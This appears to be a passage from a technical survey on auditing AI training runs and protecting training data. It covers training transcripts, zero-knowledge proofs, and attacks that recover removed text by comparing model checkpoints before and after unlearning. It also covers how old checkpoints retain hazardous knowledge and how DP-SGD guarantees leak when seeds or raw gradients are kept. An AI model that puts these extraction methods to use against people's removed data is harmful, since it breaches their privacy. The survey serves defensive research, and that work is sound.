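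However, plain hashes of separate documents also leak information. Anyone who has a letter can hash it and look for an exact match in the list, which gives a much clearer answer than the memorization test. If the letter is missing a phone number, they could find it by hashing all 10 million possible versions, which takes a laptop minutes. The developer can prevent this by adding a different secret random number to each document before hashing it, and revealing that number only when the auditor needs to see the document.

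Hashes also can't show that the developer used the data it committed to. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this with software that checks the run as it happens. After every update, the software adds fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data to a chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It also immediately repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they produce the recorded results. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

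If the developer cheats in *k* updates, the chance that the software repeats none of them is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 updates and less than 1% for 500. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the method detected added data much more reliably than the tests by Choi and colleagues did. But if the developer slips a manual into a single update, there is only a 1% chance that the software repeats that update. The checking program also runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't forge or alter it.

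Liu and Sharma describe the resulting certificate as privacy-preserving because it doesn't disclose the training method. Yet they designed it so that anyone can check whether a given text was in the training data. This helps outsiders find out whether a developer trained on a public test's questions, but a developer that trained on personal data should not publish such a certificate.

### A data centre that both sides trust

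Shavit proposes running the auditor's tests in a small data centre with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer brings the originals, and the machines check them against the hashes, retrain the chosen segments and report whether the transcript passed. The auditor sees the hashes, perhaps the distances between checkpoints, and the result.

The main cost is building and guarding the centre, which needs chips similar to those used in training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still list it among the things to be built. The task is easier for a company and an auditor under contract, who would probably need only a clean room.

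*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests reducing the amount of equipment that has to be trusted. Simple devices, separate from the machines that repeat the training, would handle security-critical jobs such as hashing, comparing results and controlling what information leaves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the proposal, calls it a working draft and leaves the problem of undisclosed data centres to others.

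Even a pass or fail result can leak data if the auditor can choose the tests. An auditor who wanted a seven-digit phone number from a letter could ask whether it was above 5,000,000, then halve the remaining range with each question. Twenty-four answers would reveal the number. Both sides should therefore approve every test program, and the centre should limit how many results it releases.

The developer might also cheat. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Retraining would then reproduce the checkpoint perfectly. They suggest requiring the code to follow the structure of gradient descent, so that the auditor's software can compute the gradients independently and compare them.

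### Confidential-computing hardware

Confidential computing would do the same job on ordinary AI chips with secure enclaves. The chip signs a statement about which program it ran, and the auditor sees that statement and the result but not the data. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common, so the equipment may cost little extra, although developers might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

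This approach is vulnerable because the developer owns the chips. Shavit writes that security researchers generally expect that an attacker with unlimited physical access could defeat the chips' protections. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

*Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains why commercial designs may not be secure enough. Manufacturers hurry to release new chips, and buyers can't easily judge how secure those chips are. Rival states may also fear deliberate weaknesses, such as the ones some people suspect the US National Security Agency put into two encryption standards. One remedy is to pass everything through two security processors, one designed by each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

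In an ordinary company audit, where the auditor might snoop but is not a foreign intelligence agency, today's enclaves could still be better than handing out copies of the transcripts. They give less assurance that the developer is honest, because the developer has the chips and a motive to tamper with them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can use one to prove that it trained a model correctly on data it had committed to, while revealing nothing more about the model or the data. The auditor sees the proof and the commitments, which work like hashes with a secret number added. The auditor usually also sees the training method, which is needed to check the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic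 Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this method is often a trade secret.

The main obstacle is computing power. *zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. A later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model, according to *zkLLMPoT*. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 experiment, would take 188 days.

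*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) considers fine-tuning with small adapters, such as LoRA, the natural place to start, because most of the weights stay fixed. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about large runs. The *System overview* proposal treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup for when they mature, which seems about right for now.

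*zkLLMPoT* avoids most of the computation by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor picks some texts, and the developer proves what loss the checkpoint has on them. The main parts of this proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. But the proof doesn't show which data the developer used or how the model was trained, so it can't replace a transcript.

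The order of the steps matters because a developer who knows the auditor's test data in advance can prepare a model or dataset that does well on them and badly on everything else. Even a flawless proof can then support a misleading claim. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that most of the earlier protocols it examined either don't specify when the developer learns the test data or assume that the developer's data or model can be trusted.

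A proof also reveals the result it proves. *zkLLMPoT* suggests using the loss on a single text to check whether that text was in the training data. An auditor who could submit unlimited texts could therefore run the usual loss-based attacks without seeing the weights. Limiting the number of texts and reporting only whether the loss is within an agreed range would make these attacks much harder.

Some rules can be checked without a training transcript. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a way to show that a data centre isn't training a frontier model, without revealing confidential information. If that is all an agreement requires, there is no reason to collect training data.

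### Recomputing records on demand

A transcript can also replace the bulkier records, since the developer can recompute them from the text, the seeds and the checkpoints. In the example run of 1.9 million steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would produce about 1,900 checkpoints. Each would take up about 84 GB, at a typical 12 bytes per weight, because it must also include the optimizer's state for the run to be replayed. With the text, the archive would take up about 164 TB, compared with 8,200 TB for the activations of one layer and 27,000 TB for the batch gradients.

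For most questions, the nearest checkpoint is close enough, and the developer can use it to compute a document's gradient or activations in seconds. To get the gradient from one exact step, the developer has to replay up to 1,000 steps. If the replay ran as fast as Choe and colleagues' gradient computation for LoGra, it would take about 31 GPU-hours and cost about $125. An auditor could request hundreds of such replays for less than it would cost to store the batch gradients.

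The developer can delete the recomputed numbers as soon as the auditor has the result. It still has to guard the archive, which is extremely sensitive, but it has to guard its training text anyway.

The developer doesn't have to keep all the text. Baker and colleagues suggest letting large data owners keep their own data and submit it when an auditor asks, so a hospital could hold its letters while the developer holds the hashes. They also suggest that the auditor pick a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and that the developer store only the chosen items. A sample would be enough to check a developer's general honesty, but it would probably miss a single dangerous document.

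### When the replay doesn't match

Computers can get different sums from the same numbers when they add them in a different order, because they round each result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow from one training step to the next.

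Replaying a training run can produce slightly different gradients. This rarely matters to an auditor who wants to know which documents influenced a behaviour, since the ranking of documents should be nearly the same. It matters more to an auditor checking for fraud, because a small undeclared addition can go unnoticed within the normal variation. Baker and colleagues report that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, so exact replay is possible even for large runs. For exact replay, the developer would also have to preserve the software and have access to the same type of chip, which could be difficult after several years.

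### When the developer must delete data

If the developer deletes a letter, nobody can exactly replay the steps from that letter's batch to the next checkpoint. Later segments can still be replayed from that checkpoint. The deletion barely affects an auditor studying other documents, but it removes almost all the evidence of what the model learned from the letter. If time allows, the developer could compute an agreed record that reveals little, such as a single probe score, before deleting the letter.

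A dishonest developer could also train on a weapons manual and later claim that privacy law had required it to delete that part of the data. If the developer had committed to hashes in advance, the auditor could see how many documents were missing and when the model had trained on them, but not what they contained. The auditor could ask to examine documents in the guarded data centre before the developer deletes them, but this would show someone else the text that a person wants erased.

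Exact replay would let a thief who has the rest of the archive check whether a particular letter was deleted from it. The thief could put a copy of the letter back in its place, repeat the training and see whether the next checkpoint was identical to the archived one. Each attempt would cost up to $125, which is affordable for one letter but not for trying 10 million phone numbers.

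## Checkpoints kept from before data was removed

Deleting a letter from the training data doesn't remove what a finished model learned from it. To remove that, the developer has to change the model itself, a process called unlearning. Exact unlearning means training again without the letter. Approximate unlearning takes far less computing power, because it adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the letter. The developer may keep the old checkpoint in case the new one causes problems or an auditor wants to compare them. A thief who steals the old checkpoint gets whatever the model learned from the letter, and one who has both checkpoints can look for what changed.

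### Comparing the models before and after

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, attacked exact unlearning, which many researchers had considered the safest kind. Their attacker knows how a removed text begins and wants the rest. They give the beginning to both models and compare the probabilities of each possible next token. If a token was much more probable before the removal than after it, it probably comes from the removed text. The attack scores each token with

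log *q* = log *p*ₙₑw + *w*(log *p*ₒₗd − log *p*ₙₑw)

Here *p*ₒₗd and *p*ₙₑw are the token's probabilities in the old and new models, and *w* sets how much the difference counts. At *w* = 1, the score is the old model's prediction. At *w* = 2, *q* is proportional to *p*ₒₗd² / *p*ₙₑw. The table shows invented probabilities for the next word in a patient's letter.

| Next word | Old model | New model | Score at *w* = 2 |
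|---|---|---|---|
| "flu" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| "HIV" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| "asthma" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The old model alone would produce "flu", but the attack picks "HIV", adds it to the text and moves on to the next token. It ignores any token less than 1/100,000 as probable as the old model's top choice. Otherwise, a nonsensical token whose probability fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion would score 10 and be picked.

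Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, on three collections of text: BBC news articles (MUSE), questions and answers about invented authors (TOFU), and harmless biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark for dangerous knowledge. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 10% of the text. They did not repeat the pretraining, so the removal was exact only for the fine-tuning data. The attacker knew the question in TOFU and the first half of each sentence in the other two collections. The table shows how often the attack recovered the rest completely.

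| Data | Phi, old model alone | Phi, both models | Llama, old model alone | Llama, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 10.1% | 22.4% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | 7.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | 6.9% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Extraction from the new model alone never recovered more than 1.3% of the texts. Keeping the old checkpoint therefore caused much of the leak by itself. Using both models recovered 1.1 to 2.8 times as many texts as using the old model alone. Comparing the models added less when the old model had memorized the texts more thoroughly.

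Wu and colleagues also invented 1,000 medical records and removed 100 of them. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth could fully recover 21 of the removed records using both models together, 14 using the old one alone, and none using the new one alone. But the old model had seen each record 11 times, which makes memorization much more likely.

Neither of the two defences tested worked well. Adding unrelated text during retraining creates other differences between the models, but even ten times as much unrelated text as removed text lowered the recovery rate only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better. With enough noise, the two models together revealed about as much as the old one alone, but the new model learned little from the remaining data.

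### Which kind of removal leaks more

Comparing the two models helped this attacker more when the removal was more exact. On TOFU, having both Phi models raised full recovery from 7.0% to 12.0% after exact unlearning, but only to between 7.3% and 9.0% after six kinds of approximate unlearning. The approximate methods also damaged the model's other knowledge, which obscured the changes that pointed to the removed text.

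*TRACE* (2026) found the opposite with an attack that doesn't need the beginning of the text. The attack first compares the two models' embedding tables. Approximate unlearning often changes only the rows for tokens in the removed texts, so the attacker gets a short list of words. They build sentences from these words and score each one by

(new perplexity − old perplexity) / (old perplexity)ᴬ

The exponent *A* grows with the length of the sentence. With *A* = 2, a removed sentence whose perplexity rose from 5 to 25 would score 0.8. An ordinary sentence that went from 10 to 11 would score 0.01, and a jumble of words that went from 1,000 to 3,000 would score 0.002. The attack keeps many different openings at first so that it can find several removed texts, then completes each opening separately.

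When the developer removed eight texts from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the attack fully recovered 90% to 96% of them, depending on the data and the unlearning method. With 128 removed texts, it recovered 71% to 74%. In a separate test on a smaller model, TinyLlama, it recovered 51% after approximate unlearning but only 5% after retraining. Approximate unlearning acts directly on the removed text, which leaves a stronger trace for this attack to use.

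The safer kind of removal therefore depends on what the attacker knows. Someone looking for a particular patient's record could use Wu and colleagues' method, while a thief who doesn't know what the developer removed would do better with *TRACE*. Both experiments removed fine-tuning data that the model had trained on several times. With TinyLlama, *TRACE* recovered 51% of the texts after four passes, 76% after five and 84% after six. Text that a model trained on only once, in pretraining, should therefore be much harder to recover.

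Compressing the new checkpoint to four bits per weight didn't reduce *TRACE*'s rate of full recovery. Removing half of its weights hindered the attack but also restored much of the model's ability to predict the removed texts. An attacker who could see only the models' output probabilities still recovered 55% of the texts from TinyLlama, compared with 76% for one who had the weights. Restricting the old model to an interface that returns probabilities therefore gives weak protection.

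Sometimes an attacker needs only the new model to learn what the developer removed. If unlearning makes a model refuse questions about a deleted person, an attacker can look for the questions it refuses. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses this to reconstruct forgotten prompts, even from models that do well on the usual tests of forgetting. The attack doesn't directly recover the deleted answers, but learning that somebody asked for their data to be removed can itself breach their privacy.

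### Using old checkpoints to remove data

Old checkpoints can also help developers remove data. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, start with a checkpoint *C* from before the model saw the unwanted text. They train it on that text to get *C*′, then subtract the resulting change from the final model's weights *W*:

new *W* = *W* − α(*C*′ − *C*)

The number α sets the size of the correction. The difference *C*′ − *C* is the forget vector, and developers can add a similar vector for text they want the model to retain. Earlier researchers computed forget vectors from the final model. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this works less well because the final model has already learned the text.

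The tests used TOFU with the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. A language model judged the answers. The "matched" column counts questions about removed authors where the answer was closest to that of a model never trained on data about those authors. RMU and NPO are approximate methods that don't use old checkpoints.

| Model and method | Forgot removed authors | Matched | Remembered other authors |
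|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, checkpoint just before the text | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| OLMo 2, checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| OLMo 2, NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1, original base model | 82% | 45% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, NPO | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1, RMU | 86% | 12% | 99% |

RMU was better at making the model forget the removed authors and remember the others. But the model often refused to answer questions about the removed authors, which could itself reveal the removal. Using stored checkpoints produced more natural behaviour, though the match was far from complete.

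The advantage was clearer when the unwanted text contained false claims about well-known subjects. These claims lowered Llama's accuracy on questions about those subjects from 64.8% to 44.3%. Using a stored checkpoint raised it to 64.0%, while the best method without one reached 49.2%. For OLMo 2, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 37.6%, and a checkpoint from just before the false text raised it to 47.8%. Even the checkpoint from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier raised it to 45.7%.

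A developer could get this benefit without keeping the checkpoints that the attacks need. The method from Rezaei and colleagues needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the text, while both attacks need one from after the model learned it. If a developer fine-tuned a model on hospital letters, it could keep the model from before the fine-tuning and delete every later version saved before the removal. This is harder for a document the model saw early in pretraining, because almost every useful checkpoint comes after that point. The developer also has to remove the document's influence before deleting the document itself, because computing the forget vector requires the text.

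The developer should delete the forget vector too. It records how the weights changed when the model was trained only on the removed text, and the DAGER attack could recover film reviews from a similar change made by 40 small updates. The attack would probably be harder with more text or larger updates. With the simplest version of the formula, anyone who has the models from before and after the removal can subtract one from the other to get α times the forget vector.

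### Evidence for auditors

An auditor may also need the old model to check whether the developer removed a text. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) measures how much the average log-probability of each text fell between the old and new models. A large drop for the removed texts but not for the others is evidence of removal. The measure clearly separated the two groups for eight of eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark, but none of the eleven also did well on all three other goals, which were forgetting, keeping other knowledge and hiding the removal from users.

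Tiwary and colleagues fix this by first widening the drop in probability where necessary. The old model then drafts every answer, and the system rejects drafts that became much less probable after the removal. This hides the removal better, but the developer must keep the old model running as long as it offers the service. A patient who asked the developer to delete their letter might reasonably object that the model trained on it is still writing the answers. An auditor could instead measure the drop once, under supervision, before the developer deletes the old weights.

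Old checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared. An auditor could test one from the middle of the example run's 1,900 checkpoints, then keep halving the remaining range. If the behaviour appeared once and persisted, eleven tests would narrow the change to a span of 1,000 training steps. The auditor would still need attribution to find the documents responsible. Rezaei and colleagues want developers to keep indexes of when models encounter information, which would make this search easier.

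### What one checkpoint reveals

In 2022, Haim and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild training images from the final weights of a small classifier. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, explain and extend the attack. When plain gradient descent trains certain simple networks until they classify every training image correctly, the weights approach a weighted sum of gradients:

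*W* = λ₁*y*₁*g*₁ + … + λₙ*y*ₙ*g*ₙ

For each image, *g* is the gradient of the network's output, *y* is 1 or −1 depending on the image's class, and λ is zero or positive. The attacker guesses the images and the values of λ and, as in gradient inversion, adjusts the guesses until the sum matches the weights. This attack can recover only images close to the boundary between the classes, because λ is zero for the rest.

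Habani and colleagues compared three optimizers. SGD uses the plain update rule. Adam scales the update for each weight separately, and Muon evens out the updates across the directions of a weight matrix. The table shows the average similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the real images. Habani and colleagues consider a reconstruction recognizable if it scores above 0.4.

| 500 training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
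|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.431 |
| Small photographs, two classes | 0.229 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.534 |

With Adam, the corresponding equations reveal only which weights are largest and whether they are positive or negative, so they give much less information about the images. Habani and colleagues don't offer this as a privacy guarantee. Muon's lead over SGD also depends on how the models are trained. With 100 photographs and a longer SGD run, SGD scored 0.623 and Muon 0.698.

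These networks were tiny and had far more weights than they needed to store their data. The photograph classifiers had about 4 million weights, while the 500 training photographs contained 1.5 million pixel values. The example language model has only one weight for about every 140 training tokens. Language models also have parts that the simple networks lack. The results are therefore weak evidence of what someone could rebuild from a large pretrained model. Prompting is a better-tested way to extract such a model's memorized text.

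### Dangerous knowledge in old weights

A checkpoint saved before the developer removed hazardous data still has the capability the developer wanted to remove. A thief who wants help with a pathogen can ask the old model directly, without reconstructing any training documents. Later improvements to the released model don't make the old checkpoint less dangerous.

Filtering the data before training avoids creating such a checkpoint. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to biological threats. The strict filter excluded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several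 hundred steps.

Filtering seems to get more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. This slowed their largest models' learning about medicine as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 7,000. Developers of biological models also filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include humans), and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins.

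O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on unfiltered data to measure the effect of filtering, and they published it. It scored only about 50% on a four-choice test of weapons-related biology, so publishing it was probably low-risk. A leading developer that trained a similar comparison model would have a much more dangerous file to protect.

Other methods put dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model so that it can be removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that directs the updates from text on a dangerous subject into reserved weights, then sets those weights to zero after training. This also works to some extent on dangerous documents that a filter has failed to label. In a test that removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights, restoring it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after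 RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. But a checkpoint saved before the weights were set to zero still contains the knowledge, so anyone who has that checkpoint can use it without this fine-tuning.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that deliberately keep knowledge of subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in separate modules, which the developer can switch off for everyone except trusted users. With a module off, models of 50 million to 5 billion weights behaved much like ones trained on filtered data. In an 800-million-weight model, each module had about 49 million weights, or about 98 MB at two bytes per weight. If the developer had published the rest of the model, a thief would need only that module's file to restore the missing subject.

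### Storing the removed documents

Filtering also creates a collection of the documents the filter rejected. Many of these are probably harmless, since Shilov and colleagues report that less than half of what O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged was hazardous. But a thief would find dangerous documents there much faster than in a whole web crawl. A developer that doesn't need the collection can delete it and keep the filter's code and settings.

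Developers have reasons to keep some of the removed documents. An auditor may want to see what the filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could let trusted users' models search a restricted database of such knowledge. However, their filtered models could readily use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A thief who stole the removed documents could therefore give them to a published, filtered model and recover part of the missing capability. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

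A limited search found no official guidance on storing removed data or the model weights saved before its removal. *TRACE* recommends exposing as few old versions as possible and strictly controlling access to checkpoints. Access to the text can be restricted too. Researchers already have to apply for access to the collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter and test their models. If the removed data is hazardous, a developer should protect the rejected documents and the old weights separately, so that one theft doesn't expose both.

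## DP-SGD and what its guarantee covers

Adding random noise to the training updates was the more effective of the two defences Wu and colleagues tested. The standard way to do this is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single training example, whatever attack they use. The guarantee covers the finished model, every checkpoint and every noisy update. It does not cover raw gradients, activations or losses from the same run, so a developer who archives them for an auditor restores the exposure that the noise removed.

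### Epsilon and delta

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy compares how probable each outcome is for two datasets that differ in one example. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call a training method *M* (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set of outcomes *S*,

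Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

If two datasets differ only in one patient's letter, the probability of any training outcome can differ between them by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from the small extra probability δ. At ε = 0, the letter makes no difference. At ε = 2, the factor is 7.4, so someone who started with even odds could become at most 88% sure that the letter was in the data. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which allows near certainty.

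In the worst case, an attacker could identify each record with probability δ. The guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) therefore repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If a person contributes 20 examples, a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example weakens to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the person, according to *How to DP-fy ML*. A patient with that many records would have almost no protection. Both values also add up across training runs. If a developer trains two models on the same letters, each with ε = 2, the guarantee against someone who has both models is only ε = 4.

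### One training step

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step in three places. It picks the batch at random, including each example with probability *q*. It then shortens, or clips, every per-example gradient *g* that is longer than a fixed length *C*:

clipped *g* = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖ / *C*)

Finally, it adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise to every entry of the sum and divides by the expected batch size. The noise is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier. The table shows the calculation for a step with two examples, *C* = 1 and σ = 1.

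| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Letter's gradient (length 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Letter's gradient after clipping | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Other gradient (length 0.5, so unchanged) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sum of the clipped gradients | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Noise | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Noisy sum | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Noisy average, used for the update | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose an attacker knows the other gradient and sees the noisy sum. If the letter had not been in the batch, the noise would have had to be (−0.1, 2.0) to produce the same sum. By the bell curve formula, the observed sum is about 2.8 times as probable with the letter as without it, which is only weak evidence. This argument depends on clipping, because without it an unusual text could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it.

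The evidence accumulates over many steps. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, each batch contains 1% of the data on average, σ is 4, and training takes 10,000 steps. With δ at 10⁻⁵, their accounting method gives an ε of about 1.26. An older method gives a looser upper limit of 9.34 for the same run.

### Which records the guarantee covers

The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient. *How to DP-fy ML* points out that this whole sequence is formally the method's output, even when the developer releases only the final model. Anything computed from that output without using the private data again has the same guarantee. A checkpoint is the starting weights plus the noisy updates so far, so a developer can keep every checkpoint and every noisy gradient without raising ε.

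| Record from a DP-SGD run | Within the guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Noisy batch gradients | Yes |
| Checkpoints, with the optimizer's state | Yes |
| Losses, activations and gradients on public test text | Yes |
| Raw gradients, for one example or a batch | No |
| Gradient norms of training examples | No |
| Activations and losses on training examples | No |
| Average training loss | No, although it reveals little when batches are large |
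| The random seed for the noise | No |
| A list of the examples in each batch | No |

An archive of noisy gradients can reveal more than the final model, even though the guarantee covers both. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) attacked models trained on small images. At large values of ε, reconstructing images from the noisy gradients gave errors orders of magnitude smaller than reconstructing them from the final model alone. Someone who steals the noisy gradients can therefore get closer to the limit that ε sets on reconstruction than someone who downloads the model.

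DP-SGD's guarantee does not cover the raw records. DP-SGD has to compute a gradient for each example in order to clip it, so the developer's software handles the most dangerous data, the per-example gradients, at every step. Someone who obtained one of these gradients could use DAGER on it just as in an ordinary run. Clipping would not prevent this, because it shortens a gradient without changing its span. The guarantee does not even cover the per-example loss traces used to compute LT-IQR.

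Engineers can easily make the mistake of saving the seed for the noise, because they keep seeds to repeat runs. With the seed, a thief can regenerate the noise in the table (−0.7, 1.2) and subtract it to get the exact sum. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) warns more generally that a noisy answer and the noise can each be harmless separately but reveal the true answer together. A training transcript meant for exact replay must contain the noise or its seed, so anyone who gets the transcript of a DP-SGD run can undo the protection, even without the text.

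*How to DP-fy ML* notes that the guarantee is meaningful only if the developer protects the raw data and the values computed before noise is added, and that insiders and data breaches may bypass it entirely. *DataGuard* (2026) describes chips that enforce this protection by releasing results only after clipping and noise. The design treats any attempt to send out raw gradients as an attack, so an auditor could not collect per-example gradients from these chips even with the developer's consent. When several parties train together, each can add a small share of the noise before secure aggregation, so nobody ever holds the exact sum.

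### Batches that must stay secret

The low ε in the example from Abadi and colleagues depends on the attacker not knowing which batches might have contained the letter. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains that this uncertainty protects people even when the training uses their data. If the letter has a 1% chance of being in the batch at each of 10,000 steps, it is used in about 100 of them. An attacker who knows which 100 can ignore the other 9,900 or so updates.

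The effect on ε is easy to calculate. If the attacker knows the *k* steps that used an example, the results with and without the example differ by

μ = √*k* / σ

standard deviations. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives the exact conversion to ε and δ, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a number from a standard bell curve is below *x*:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − *e*^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

With 100 steps and σ = 4, μ is 2.5, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives an ε of about 13. Logging the order of the data would raise ε from 1.26 to about 13, although the noise added to each update would not change. For the same reason, the smaller ε requires the developer to discard the seed that chose the batches.

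Random batches vary in size, and the sizes must stay secret too. Feldman and colleagues show that the usual guarantee no longer applies as stated once someone can count the examples in each batch. They fix this by adding a random number of empty dummy examples before anyone sees the count. In their tests, this raised ε by less than 1% once the average number of dummies matched the normal variation in batch size. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), the original method divides by the expected batch size, but a later variant used in some software divides by the actual size, which makes each update depend on the count.

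Developers don't always draw batches the way the privacy analysis assumes. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and cut it into batches for efficiency, but their analysis assumes that each example is drawn independently. Feldman and colleagues cite later work showing that shuffling can give a much weaker guarantee. An auditor who reads only the reported ε would not notice the difference.

### Why reconstruction takes less noise to stop

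A safeguard that leaks the single bit of membership can still withhold a longer secret, such as a phone number. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle measure this with an attacker who knows all the training data except one example and has a list of *n* equally likely candidates for it. Without seeing any output, the attacker would pick the right one with probability 1/*n*. If δ is zero, seeing the output can raise that to at most

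*e*^ε / *n*

The table applies this limit to two kinds of secret, and the earlier limit to membership.

| What the attacker wants to know | Chance beforehand | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a letter was in the data | 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| Which of ten diagnoses it contains | 10% | 74% | None |
| A seven-digit phone number in it | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 450 |

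At ε = 10, an attacker might be practically certain that the developer used the letter and still have almost no chance of finding the number. A developer who cares only about long secrets can therefore accept a larger ε and add less noise. But a short secret, such as the diagnosis, can leak at values of ε that protect a long one. So can the only missing temperature in a recipe, if there are few plausible values.

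This formula often overestimates what an attacker can do against DP-SGD, so Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle calculated tighter limits directly from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. To test these limits, they built an attack that subtracts the gradients of all the known examples from the noisy gradient at each step, then takes the dot product of the result with each candidate's clipped gradient. It picks the candidate with the highest total over all steps. With ten candidate images, the attack did almost as well as the new limit allows, so a better attack could gain little. An attack without a list of candidates began to work well only under far weaker protection, at ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small photographs.

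Accepting a larger ε can improve accuracy substantially. In one experiment, fine-tuning the last layer of an image classifier gave 61.9% accuracy at ε = 1 and 89.1% at ε = 10, compared with 93.9% for the best model without a guarantee.

They also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. At ε = 4 and 100 steps, the attack picked the right image out of ten about 15% of the time when each batch held 1% of the data, and 32% when it held 99%. The upper limits on its success were about 20% and 35%. A developer who reports ε to an auditor should also report the sampling rate, σ and the number of steps. Reporting ordinary settings like these reveals nothing about any training example.

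### TIGER and noise without a guarantee

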